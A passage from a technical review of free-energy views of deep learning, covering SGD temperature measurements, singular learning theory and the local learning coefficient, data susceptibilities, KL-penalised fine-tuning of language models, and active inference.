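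Kunin and colleagues also plotted each position against its velocity and saw noisy rotations. They argue that the combined path fills a surface instead of closing on itself, because the rotations in a real network have many unrelated frequencies. If they are right, the term "limit cycles" in Chaudhari and Soatto's title is inaccurate. The rotations also don't necessarily mean that the system is out of equilibrium. The training used momentum, and a pendulum at thermal equilibrium also circles when its position is plotted against its velocity.

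### Reading a temperature from the loss and the entropy

In all of this work the temperature comes from a formula, whereas Sadrtdinov and colleagues treat it as a quantity to measure. They hypothesise that SGD with a fixed learning rate minimises the thermodynamic free energy $U-TS$, where $U$ is the average training loss and the temperature $T$ increases with the learning rate.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues use fully scale-invariant networks. They project the weights back onto a sphere of radius one after every step so that the length of the weight vector does not alter the effective learning rate. Their main experiments train a four-layer convolutional network on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with batches of 128 and 1.6 million steps per run, at 28 learning rates between 0.00001 and 1. They compare an underparameterised version, which has 8 channels per layer and cannot fit every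 training image, with an overparameterised version, which has 64 and can. They repeat the comparison with ResNet-18 and on CIFAR-100.

Entropy is much harder to measure than loss, because a reliable estimate needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of weights. Sadrtdinov and colleagues use an approximation. They save $N=1{,}000$ snapshots of the weights, link each one to its 50 nearest neighbours, and add up the lengths of the links to get a total $L_k$. For $d$ weights, the estimate is

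$$S=d\left(\log L_k-\frac{d-1}{d}\log N\right)$$

Weights that wander widely leave snapshots far apart, which gives long links and a high entropy. The estimate is at best correct up to an unknown constant, but the constant cancels when they compute the temperature. For $U(\eta)-T\,S(\eta)$ to have its minimum at a particular learning rate, its derivative there must be zero, so

$$T=\frac{dU}{dS}$$

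This is the slope of the loss plotted against the entropy.

In the underparameterised network, loss and entropy settled at steady values that were higher at higher learning rates, and the temperature rose smoothly with the learning rate. The overparameterised network behaved the same way at learning rates between about 0.001 and 0.005, but at lower rates its loss and entropy kept falling and never reached a steady state. Sadrtdinov and colleagues computed the slope from moment to moment along a single run and found that it decayed towards zero. At zero temperature the free energy is just the loss, so the weights can converge to a minimum.

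This evidence is weaker than the phrase "SGD minimises free energy" suggests. The temperature is fitted so that the minimum falls in the right place, and each distribution is compared only with those produced by other learning rates, not with all possible distributions over weights. The comparison used smoothed curves and covered 18 learning rates for the small network and 11 for the large one, after excluding runs that had not settled and rates so high that the network behaved almost randomly. The hypothesis could have failed if the slope had decreased as the learning rate rose, but the slope increased over the remaining rates in every setup.

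Mandt and colleagues' formulas show how little that requires. In a quadratic bowl with constant noise of any shape, the average loss above the minimum is $\frac{\eta}{4b}\mathrm{Tr}\,C$ and the entropy is $\frac d2\log\eta$ plus a constant. The slope is

$$\frac{dU}{dS}=\frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Tr}\,C}{2bd},$$

which rises in proportion to the learning rate. This holds even if the noise is proportional to the curvature, when the stationary distribution is not a Gibbs distribution on the loss and some other distribution has a lower free energy at the same temperature. A smoothly rising slope therefore does not establish that SGD minimises the free energy in general. It does show that loss and entropy keep an orderly relation in real networks, whose losses are not quadratic bowls.

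### Why the temperature vanishes in large networks

The difference between small and large networks comes from the noise near a minimum. Sadrtdinov and colleagues describe this noise with a signal-to-noise ratio, the length of the full gradient divided by the typical size of the random error in one example's gradient.

In an underparameterised network, no setting of the weights minimises the loss on every example. At the weights that minimise the average loss, the gradients for individual examples average to zero, but none of them needs to be zero. As SGD approaches this point, the average gradient shrinks, but the noise from sampling examples remains. SGD stays at the distance where the two balance, and a larger learning rate increases that distance. For instance, if a single weight is trained on two examples with losses $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(w+1)^2$, the average loss is lowest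 at $w=0$, but each example alone pulls the weight away from it. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1, the weight keeps fluctuating around zero, with a variance of about 0.053.

An overparameterised network can satisfy every example at once, and at such a point all the individual gradients vanish together. Let $H_i$ be the curvature matrix of example $i$ and $H$ the average of these matrices. At a small distance $\delta$ from the minimum in direction $r$, the gradient of example $i$ is $\delta H_ir$, so

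$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio}=\frac{|Hr|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}|H_ir|^2-|Hr|^2}}$$

As the weights approach the minimum, the noise in the gradient shrinks as fast as the average gradient, so with a small enough learning rate they converge to it. If two training examples have losses $\tfrac12w^2$ and $\tfrac32w^2$, each step at a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the weight by either 0.9 or 0.7, so the weight goes to zero even though the order is random.

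Sadrtdinov and colleagues built a three-dimensional version on a sphere, where each example has zero loss along one great circle. Two great circles always cross, so two examples have a common solution, and SGD converged to it, with the loss reaching $10^{-16}$. A third circle generally misses the crossing points, so three examples have no common solution, and SGD fluctuated around a compromise between them.

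The real network only partly fitted this explanation. If it were strictly overparameterised, the individual gradients would shrink in proportion to the full gradient. Instead they shrank roughly as its 0.78th power, and the signal-to-noise ratio kept falling. The exponent moved towards 1 with fewer training images. On the full dataset, the gradients might eventually shrink together or the noise might level off, but finding out which would take an impractically long run. Sadrtdinov and colleagues also list as limitations that they varied only the learning rate, used plain SGD without momentum, and relied on an entropy estimate that may be biased.

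### Pressure, volume and a symmetry

A follow-up by Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, lets the length $r$ of the weight vector change. Weight decay $\lambda$ shrinks the vector and plays the role of pressure, while $r^2/2$ plays the role of volume. For isotropic noise, they prove that the stationary distribution is a Gibbs distribution and that these quantities obey the ideal gas law, with pressure times volume proportional to temperature.

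For real networks they follow Chaudhari and Soatto and replace the loss with an unknown potential. They acknowledge that nobody can then check the minimisation directly. This sits awkwardly with the earlier experiments, which had used the training loss as the energy. What they can check is a consequence of the theory, a so-called Maxwell relation between the entropy and the two settings of the optimiser:

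$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial\log\eta}-\frac{\partial S}{\partial\log\lambda}=\frac{d-1}{2}$$

In a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps per run, the two sides agreed to within about 3%.

Itin showed that this agreement is not evidence of thermal equilibrium. If all the weights of a scale-invariant network are multiplied by $a$, its gradients shrink by the same factor, so multiplying the learning rate by $a^2$ and dividing the weight decay by $a^2$ reproduces the original run exactly, scaled up by $a$. The distribution on the sphere is stretched by $a$ in $d-1$ dimensions, which adds $(d-1)\log a$ to its entropy. Dividing this by the change of $2\log a$ in $\log\eta$ gives the Maxwell relation. The argument uses no Gibbs distribution or free energy, and it holds for any noise whose stationary state shares the scaling symmetry.

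Itin tested for disequilibrium directly by measuring a quantity that changes sign when two successive settings of the weights are swapped. Its average is zero if training looks the same forwards and backwards. The average was not zero in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the two directions could in principle be told apart. However, some of those runs may not have been fully stationary, and finite steps can break the symmetry even when the underlying continuous motion is reversible.

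## The view that free energy decides which solution is learned

Research on the noise in SGD mostly describes how the weights spread out after training has reached a region of low loss. Singular learning theory (SLT), which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, concerns which region a learner will favour when several fit the data. A learner that follows Bayes' rule puts most of its posterior probability where the Bayesian free energy is lowest. This free energy depends on how well the best weights in a region fit the data and on the volume of nearby weights that fit almost as well.

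### Why neural networks are singular

Suppose a linear network has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and turns an input $x$ into the output $abx$. If the correct output is always $x$, every pair of weights with $ab=1$ fits perfectly, including $(1, 1)$, $(2, \tfrac12)$ and $(4, \tfrac14)$. These pairs form a curve, and moving along it does not change the function.

If the correct answer is always zero, every pair with $a=0$ or $b=0$ fits perfectly. These pairs form two lines that cross at the origin. If the loss is half the squared error and the inputs have a mean square of 1, the loss is $\tfrac12a^2b^2$. All its second derivatives are zero at the origin, so no quadratic bowl describes the loss there.

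Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix has full rank everywhere. All other models are singular, including neural networks with many layers, according to *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020). One cause is unused capacity, as in the example, where $b$ has no effect once $a$ is zero. *Dead Directions* (2026) calls this degeneracy informative because it reflects how much of a network's capacity the task uses.

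With enough data, the posterior of a regular model is close to a Gaussian around the best weights, as in the quadratic bowl that Mandt and colleagues assume. This approximation fails for singular models. Watanabe notes that in deep learning, the matrix of curvatures near the trained weights generally has a rank far below the number of weights.

### Measuring the room around a solution

SLT replaces curvature with a measure of volume. Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of the population loss, which is the loss averaged over all the data the source could produce. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

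$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac1\epsilon\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the LLC from a coefficient that Watanabe had defined for the whole weight space. A low LLC means that the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance $\epsilon$ falls, which leaves a large volume of weights close to the solution. If $m=1$, the LLC is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time $\epsilon$ halves.

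| Loss near the minimum | LLC |
|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | 1 |
| $w_1^2$ ($w_2$ has no effect) | 1/2 |
| $w_1^4+w_2^4$ | 1/2 |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | 1/2, with $m=2$ |
| $w_1^2w_2^4$ | 1/4 |

When the loss is a sum of separate terms, each quadratic direction contributes ½ to the LLC, each quartic direction contributes ¼, and an unused weight contributes nothing. A regular model with $d$ weights therefore has an LLC of $d/2$.

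Other losses require a theorem from algebraic geometry that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It guarantees coordinates $u$ in which the excess loss is locally a product of powers $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$ and the volume element has a factor $|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|$. The LLC is the smallest value of $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$. The loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ is already a product, with $k=(1,2)$ and $h=(0,0)$, so the LLC is ¼, the smaller of ½ and ¼. For $w_1^2+w_2^2$, substituting $w_1=u_1$ and $w_2=u_1u_2$ gives $u_1^2(1+u_2^2)$ and a volume factor of $|u_1|$, so the LLC is $(1+1)/2=1$.

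### The free energy of a region

In the Bayesian free energy of a region $U$ around $w^*$, the integral of $e^{-nL(w)}p(w)$ runs over that region only. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ add almost nothing to the integral. Its value is therefore roughly $e^{-nL(w^*)}$ times the volume $V(1/n)$, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. Taking the negative log gives Watanabe's formula:

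$$F_n(U)=nL(w^*)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O(1)$$

The first term is the total misfit to the $n$ training examples. The second penalizes complexity, and the third is a smaller correction that vanishes when $m=1$. The remainder, which includes the effect of the prior, stays bounded as $n$ grows.

Ordinary curvature also contributes only to the remainder. The wide and sharp valleys of the earlier example both have an LLC of ½, and their Bayesian free energies differ by 0.693 for every $n$. A difference in LLC matters more as data accumulate, because it is multiplied by $\log n$. If two solutions fit equally well and their LLCs differ by 1, the posterior odds in favour of the simpler one are about $n$ to 1.

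The choice is harder when the simpler solution fits less well. Let the complex solution have a loss lower by $\Delta L$ and an LLC higher by $\Delta\lambda$. Ignoring the smaller terms, the two free energies are equal when $n\,\Delta L=\Delta\lambda\log n$, or

$$\frac{n}{\log n}=\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}$$

The left side rises with $n$ once there are more than a few examples. The posterior puts more probability on the simple, less accurate solution until $n$ passes the critical sample size that solves this equation, and then puts more on the complex, more accurate one. Researchers call this internal model selection because the choice is between regions of one network's weight space.

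For an LLC gap of 50 and a loss gap of 0.01, $n/\log n$ must equal 5,000, which gives a critical sample size of about 54,500. Near that size, each new example shifts the difference in free energy by about 0.009. The preference therefore changes abruptly, from odds of 100 to 1 for the simple solution about 500 examples before the critical size to 100 to 1 for the complex one about 500 examples after it. A difference of 10 in the neglected constants would move the critical size by about 1,100 examples, or 2%. Random variation between datasets would also move it.

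### Estimating the LLC by noisy sampling

Nobody can compute $V(\epsilon)$ directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead start from the trained weights $w^*$ and let them wander. Each step of their sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, follows the gradient on a random batch, pulls the weights back towards $w^*$ and adds Gaussian noise. After many steps the sampler has approximately drawn weights from the distribution

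$$p(w)\propto\exp\left(-n\beta L(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}|w-w^*|^2\right),\qquad\beta=\frac{1}{\log n},$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the pull. The estimate is the average rise in loss, rescaled:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_p[L(w)]-L(w^*)\right)$$

This works because the average excess loss in a quadratic direction is $T/2$, as in the two valleys. Here $T=1/(n\beta)$, so each quadratic direction adds ½ to $\hat\lambda$. In a quartic direction the average excess loss is $T/4$, which adds ¼. More generally, if the volume grows as $\epsilon^\lambda$, the average excess loss is $\lambda T$.

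Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear functions, because Miki Aoyagi had derived their exact learning coefficients. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights. No exact value is known for image classifiers such as ResNet-18, so only comparisons between similar runs are meaningful for them. In these comparisons, higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum all led to solutions with a lower LLC. Whether a lower LLC means a lower test error is a separate question.

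### Polygons in a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the critical sample size in a network small enough to analyse exactly. In each input, five of six numbers are zero and the sixth is a random number between 0 and 1. The network is trained to compress the six numbers into two and then reconstruct them, using the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}Wx+b)$. The matrix $W$ has six columns of two numbers each, which Chen and colleagues draw as six arrows in a plane.

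They proved that regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where its gradient is zero. In the 6-gon, the tips of all six arrows form a hexagon. In the 5-gon, the tips of five arrows form a pentagon, and the network does not represent the sixth input.

The 6-gon has a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5. The network has 18 parameters, but rotating all the arrows together changes nothing, so only 17 count, and the LLC is half of that. The 5-gon has a higher loss, 0.06874, but its sixth arrow and that arrow's bias are free to vary. This removes three more parameters and lowers the LLC to 7.

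These values give $n/\log n=1.5/0.02055$, so the critical sample size is about 445. Chen and colleagues also included a constant for the prior, which favours small weights and so disfavours the 6-gon. This raised the prediction to 601. They drew samples from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, using ten datasets for each sample size. The posterior moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 examples.

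This is good evidence that the formula can work with finite data, at least in a tiny network. However, the close agreement depends on the constant, and Chen and colleagues say such constants are not well understood.

They next trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a 4-gon. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the known critical points, and in about a quarter of 30 runs it dropped suddenly from one plateau to another. With each drop the estimated LLC rose. (For the most degenerate solutions some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC, though their order was right.)

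Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is that every such jump during training corresponds to a transition in the posterior between the same two solutions at some sample size. Their analysis supported the hypothesis for all but two of the observed jumps and was inconclusive for those two. The hypothesis is fairly easy to satisfy, because any jump that lowers the loss and raises the LLC has a critical sample size unless the constants prevent it. It also does not predict when a jump will happen during training.

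Not every transition in the posterior has a counterpart in training. None of the observed jumps went from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although the 6-gon has higher posterior probability at 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that the jump may be possible but very unlikely at any given step.

### A theory of Bayesian learning

Supporters of SLT acknowledge this gap. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) write that most of its results concern Bayesian inference, and that SGD does not necessarily find the weights that are most probable under the posterior. The formula describes what happens as the number of examples grows, whereas in a training run the dataset usually stays fixed while the number of steps grows. Applying the formula to training therefore requires the further hypothesis that the solutions SGD tends to find at later steps resemble those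 the posterior concentrates on at larger sample sizes.

Proponents of this view cite one experiment, in which Liam Carroll and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on linear regression problems. SGD first approached a general solution with a lower estimated LLC, then moved to a memorising solution with a higher one. The posterior would make the same shift with more data.

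Some uses of SLT don't require free energy to decide which solution is learned. The sampler explores the weights around the point SGD has reached, so the LLC can describe that point even if the posterior puts more probability near another.

### Stages in the training of transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) at many points during the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They treated each plateau in the LLC curve as a boundary between stages, and looked for changes in the model's behavior only after setting these boundaries.

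In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token (a word or part of a word) tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common sequences of three and four tokens. Over the next two stages, which ended at step 17,000, it developed an induction circuit, which completes repeated phrases. If "the cat" has appeared earlier, the circuit predicts "cat" after the next "the". The circuit is a group of attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. Hoogland and colleagues found no important change in the fifth stage.

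They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights to infer a linear function from examples in its input. The transformer first ignored the examples and then learned to use them. The LLC showed clear stage boundaries that curvature-based statistics did not. Runs with different random seeds gave similar stages in both settings.

The simple account of rising complexity does not explain why the LLC sometimes fell. In the language model, it fell while the first part of the induction circuit formed. In the regression model, it fell during two late stages, as many weights in the normalisation layers shrank to zero and the model became worse at handling unusually large inputs. A lower LLC at the same loss would also reduce the Bayesian free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full explanation as an open problem. They describe their evidence as preliminary and call for work on whether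 changes in the LLC cause changes in structure.

The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum, which a network in mid-training has not reached. If the sampler's pull is too weak, the weights move to a better solution, and if its steps are too small, the estimate doesn't settle. The estimates for the language model took about 200 hours on a graphics processor.

### How a network responds to its data

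The LLC describes a whole solution with one number. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, study the network's internal structure using susceptibility, which in physics measures how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a small magnetic field. They replace the magnetic field with a small change in the training data, such as a larger share of computer code or legal text.

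Let $h$ be the size of the change and $\Delta L$ the rate at which it alters the loss at given weights. Let $\phi(w)$ be some property of the network. Its posterior average depends on $h$ through the factor $e^{-n\beta L(w)}$, and differentiating this factor gives

$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\frac{d}{dh}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L),$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together under the posterior. The right side involves only the original data, so the same noisy sampler can estimate it without retraining the network. For $\phi$, Baker and colleagues use the rise in loss when only the weights of one attention head vary. The susceptibility is then roughly the rate at which that head's LLC changes with the data.

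They also compute a value for each token in its context and subtract the head's average. A negative result means that disturbing the head in ways that make the token less likely also tends to raise the overall loss, so the head is probably helping to predict that token. A positive result suggests that the head hinders that prediction.

Baker and colleagues collected these values for the 16 heads of the small language model and looked for their main patterns of variation. This separated the heads of the induction circuit from those that handle common sequences. These distinctions account for little of the variation, since the first pattern alone explained 95% of it in one layer and 99% in the other. In a language model with 14 million weights, *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped 780,000 such sets of values and found responses to hundreds of patterns in text, from basic syntax to the conventions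 of particular fields.

### Choosing data to shape a network

If susceptibilities describe how data change a network's internal structure, a researcher can also use them in reverse, to find data that would produce a desired structure. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call this method patterning. They write the response as $d\mu=\chi\,dh$, where $dh$ lists the changes in the weight given to each kind of data and $d\mu$ lists the resulting changes in structure. The smallest change in the data that produces a desired $d\mu$ is

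$$dh=\chi^{\dagger}d\mu,$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that also exists for matrices that are not square.

Their first target was the induction circuit. They used susceptibilities to pick out the tokens most closely tied to it, multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each factor. With a factor of 0, induction heads almost never formed. With factors of 2 and 4 they formed sooner, and models trained with a factor of 4 often had three of them instead of the usual one or two. This confirms that the method finds the right tokens. It is weak evidence for the role of free energy, because most theories of learning predict that a network won't learn to complete repeated phrases if it isn't rewarded for doing so.

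The second experiment is a better test. Transformers learned to judge whether a sequence of parentheses is correctly nested, but the training data left out every incorrectly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. The omitted sequences, such as "))((", show which rule the model learned, because only a model that counts would accept them.

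Wang and Murfet looked for training examples with very different susceptibilities under the two rules. They found two types and added more examples of each to the original data, making two new training sets. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have two extra parentheses of one kind, and their running count of opening minus closing parentheses is mostly below zero. Both rules reject both types, so the new examples don't directly favour either rule.

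| Training data | Predicted effect | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences, 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | more counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | more nesting | 0.497 |

Both shifts went in the predicted direction, and with the "almost nested" data all 100 models learned to count. LLC measurements confirmed the expected mechanism in that case, since the LLC rose for models that check nesting and hardly changed for models that count. In the other case, Wang and Murfet had meant to raise the LLC of counting, but the LLC fell for both rules, and fell more for nesting. They suspect the change in the data was too large for a theory that assumes small changes.

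Training on the original data also produced a mixture of the two rules. Both rules had the same training loss, so if the Bayesian free energy alone decided the outcome, almost every run would learn the same rule even if the LLC gap were only 1. The experiment suggests that LLC differences influence what SGD learns but do not fully determine it. Wang and Murfet call the link between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis, not a theorem, and count their results as further evidence for it.

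Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, made a similar prediction about physical data. They trained a transformer with 15 million weights to generate 16-by-16 grids in which a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. The density of occupied sites varied between grids. Susceptibilities at the sites that had to be occupied to complete a path suggested that the model would learn more about such paths from sparser grids. Retraining confirmed this. Models given more of the sparse grids learned to produce connected paths sooner, and models given more of the dense grids learned later. In a second network, which simulated colliding grains, the susceptibility changed sign at about the time the network learned to handle collisions.

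## The view that agents act to minimise free energy

Two groups of researchers describe a trained agent's choice of action as the minimisation of a variational free energy. One group works on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and treats the right action as an unknown to infer. The other follows the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who derives both perception and action from a principle about systems that persist. In both accounts, the unknowns are actions and states of the world rather than a network's weights.

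### Acting well as a problem of inference

In reinforcement learning, an agent in state $s_t$ takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and moves to a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the usual aim is to maximise the expected total reward. Control as inference replaces this aim with the problem of inferring what the agent probably did, given that it succeeded.

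For this question to make sense, success has to be something the agent could observe. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, describe the standard device, a variable $O_t$ that equals 1 if step $t$ was optimal, with

$$p(O_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)=e^{r(s_t,a_t)}$$

The rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability. A step with reward 0 is then certain to count as a success, and a step with reward $-2$ has a probability of 0.135. Multiplying over the steps of a trajectory $\tau$ and applying Bayes' rule gives

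$$p(\tau\mid O=1)\;\propto\;p(\tau)\,e^{\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)},$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under a default policy.

Variational inference approximates this posterior with a distribution $q$ over trajectories. The agent controls its own policy $q(a\mid s)$ but not the way the world responds, so $q$ and $p$ share the same dynamics, which cancel in the KL divergence. The variational free energy becomes

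$$F_{\mathrm{var}}[q]=\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t -r(s_t,a_t)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(a_t\mid s_t)\,\Vert\,p(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

If the default policy chooses among $K$ actions with equal probability, each divergence is $\log K$ minus the entropy of the agent's policy. Minimising the free energy is then the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+S\big[q(\cdot\mid s_t)\big]\Big],$$

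the expected reward plus a bonus for entropy. The bonus keeps the agent trying different actions, and Millidge and colleagues list better exploration and more stable training among its benefits. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, maximises an objective of this kind.

Holding the dynamics fixed matters when outcomes are random. Suppose a safe action has reward $-1$, while a gamble gives 0 or $-10$ with equal chance. The probability of success is 0.37 for the safe action and 0.50 for the gamble. The exact posterior therefore gives the gamble a probability of 58%, although its average reward is $-5$, because conditioning on success amounts to assuming good luck. With the dynamics fixed, each action's weight is the exponential of its average reward, so the safe action has a probability of 98%.

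### Fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty

The same mathematics applies to a standard way of adapting language models to human preferences. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its texts $x$ receive a high reward $r(x)$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that reward alone is a poor objective, because the optimal model puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen milder forms of this collapse, such as repetitive and less fluent text, in translation, summarisation and code generation.

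Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model $p_0$:

$$J[q]=\mathbb{E}_q[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,p_0)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ acts as a temperature here, whereas in singular learning theory the same letter stands for an inverse temperature. To find the optimum, define the original model reweighted by exponentiated reward,

$$q^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

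where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for $r(x)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J[q]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,q^*)$$

The algebra is the same as for the Gibbs distribution, so $q^*$ is the optimum. In Bayesian terms, the original model is the prior, $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ is the likelihood, and $-J/\beta$ is a variational free energy.

Suppose the original model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The first has reward 0, the second has reward 1, and $\beta=0.25$. The weights are $0.9\times e^0=0.9$ and $0.1\times e^4\approx5.46$, so the probability of the second answer rises to $5.46/6.36\approx0.86$. The objective is 0.46, compared with 0.10 for the unchanged model and 0.42 for a model that always gives the second answer. A stronger penalty of $\beta=1$ would raise the second answer's probability only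 to 0.23, while $\beta=0.1$ would raise it above 0.999.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same proof to whole trajectories of language-model agents. But the optimum is taken over all distributions, and an agent in a partly random world can produce only some of them, for the reason the gamble illustrates.

Korbak and colleagues value the Bayesian view mainly because it separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. If a chatbot must never swear, for example, the target is the original model restricted to texts without swear words. A developer can train a model towards that target, or keep the original model and discard every output that contains a swear word. Korbak and colleagues also argue that training succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward. Maximising reward without a divergence leads to collapse, while a method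 that minimises a different divergence, and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gives comparable results.

They concede that their account does not explain why, in the experiments, the expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The formula for $q^*$ does imply this relation if rewards under the original model are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean reward under $q^*$ is then $\sigma^2/\beta$ higher than under the original model, and the divergence is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. But the theory does not imply that a model passes through the optima for successive values of $\beta$ during training.

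The result also describes the end point of training, which developers may not reach. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence.

### The free energy principle

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, begin with physics instead of rewards. They assume that things exist and work out what those things must do as a result, whereas many biological theories try to explain what things must do in order to exist. They describe the world with a Langevin equation, $\dot x=f(x)$ plus random fluctuations of strength $\Gamma$, and assume that it has a steady state, a probability density $p(x)$ that stays the same over the period of interest.

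A thing also needs a boundary. Friston and colleagues define one statistically, as a set of states $b$ that makes the internal states $\mu$ and the external states $\eta$ conditionally independent:

$$p(\mu,\eta\mid b)=p(\mu\mid b)\,p(\eta\mid b)$$

This boundary is a Markov blanket. For an animal, it would consist roughly of the sense organs and muscles, through which the animal and the world affect each other. Anyone who knew the exact state of the blanket would learn nothing more about the outside by looking inside.

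The internal and external states still vary together because both interact with the blanket. In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023) therefore treat the internal states as the parameters of a "belief", meaning a probability distribution, about the external ones. They claim only that such systems look as if they were estimating the causes of their sensations.

The principle then follows from the steady state. With surprise $\Im(x)=-\log p(x)$, and leaving out a correction term, the flow has two parts:

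$$f(x)=-\Gamma\,\nabla\Im(x)+Q\,\nabla\Im(x)$$

The first part moves the system towards less surprising states. The second, in which $Q$ is an antisymmetric matrix, circulates among equally surprising states. Chaudhari and Soatto split the motion of SGD in a similar way, with their potential $\Phi$ in place of surprise. Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise, so Friston and colleagues can describe the internal states as inferring what lies outside the system, and the active states, such as those of muscles, as keeping the system in its usual range.

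The free energy principle also has a least-action form. The action of a path is its negative log probability, and when fluctuations are small, the path of least action is the one without fluctuations, $\dot x=f(x)$. This construction works for any first-order flow, as does Pehle and Slotine's action. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the principle is not falsifiable as mathematics and that a testable theory begins with choosing a particular generative model.

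### From perception to planning

Active inference uses generative models to explain or build agents. A generative model $p(o,s)$ gives the joint probability of observations $o$ and hidden states $s$, such as a thermometer's reading and the room's true temperature. The agent perceives by adjusting a distribution $q(s)$ to lower the variational free energy, with hidden states in place of weights and observations in place of training data. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (Gershman, 2019) notes that this is just Bayes' rule unless the modeller restricts $q$.

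A plan concerns observations that have not happened yet, so the agent has to average over what it expects to see. The expected free energy of a plan $\pi$ is

$$G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\log q(s\mid\pi)-\log\tilde p(o,s)\big]$$

The tilde marks a model with preferences built in, in which the observations the agent seeks have a high probability. Writing $\tilde p(o,s)$ as $q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\tilde p(o)$ splits the average into two terms:

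$$G(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log\tilde p(o)\big]-\mathbb{E}_q\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\Vert\,q(s\mid\pi)\big)\big]$$

The first term is low when the plan leads to preferred observations. The divergence in the second term is the information gain, which is how much the observations would change the agent's beliefs about the hidden states. A plan with a low expected free energy therefore tends to lead to preferred observations, give the agent information about the hidden states, or both.

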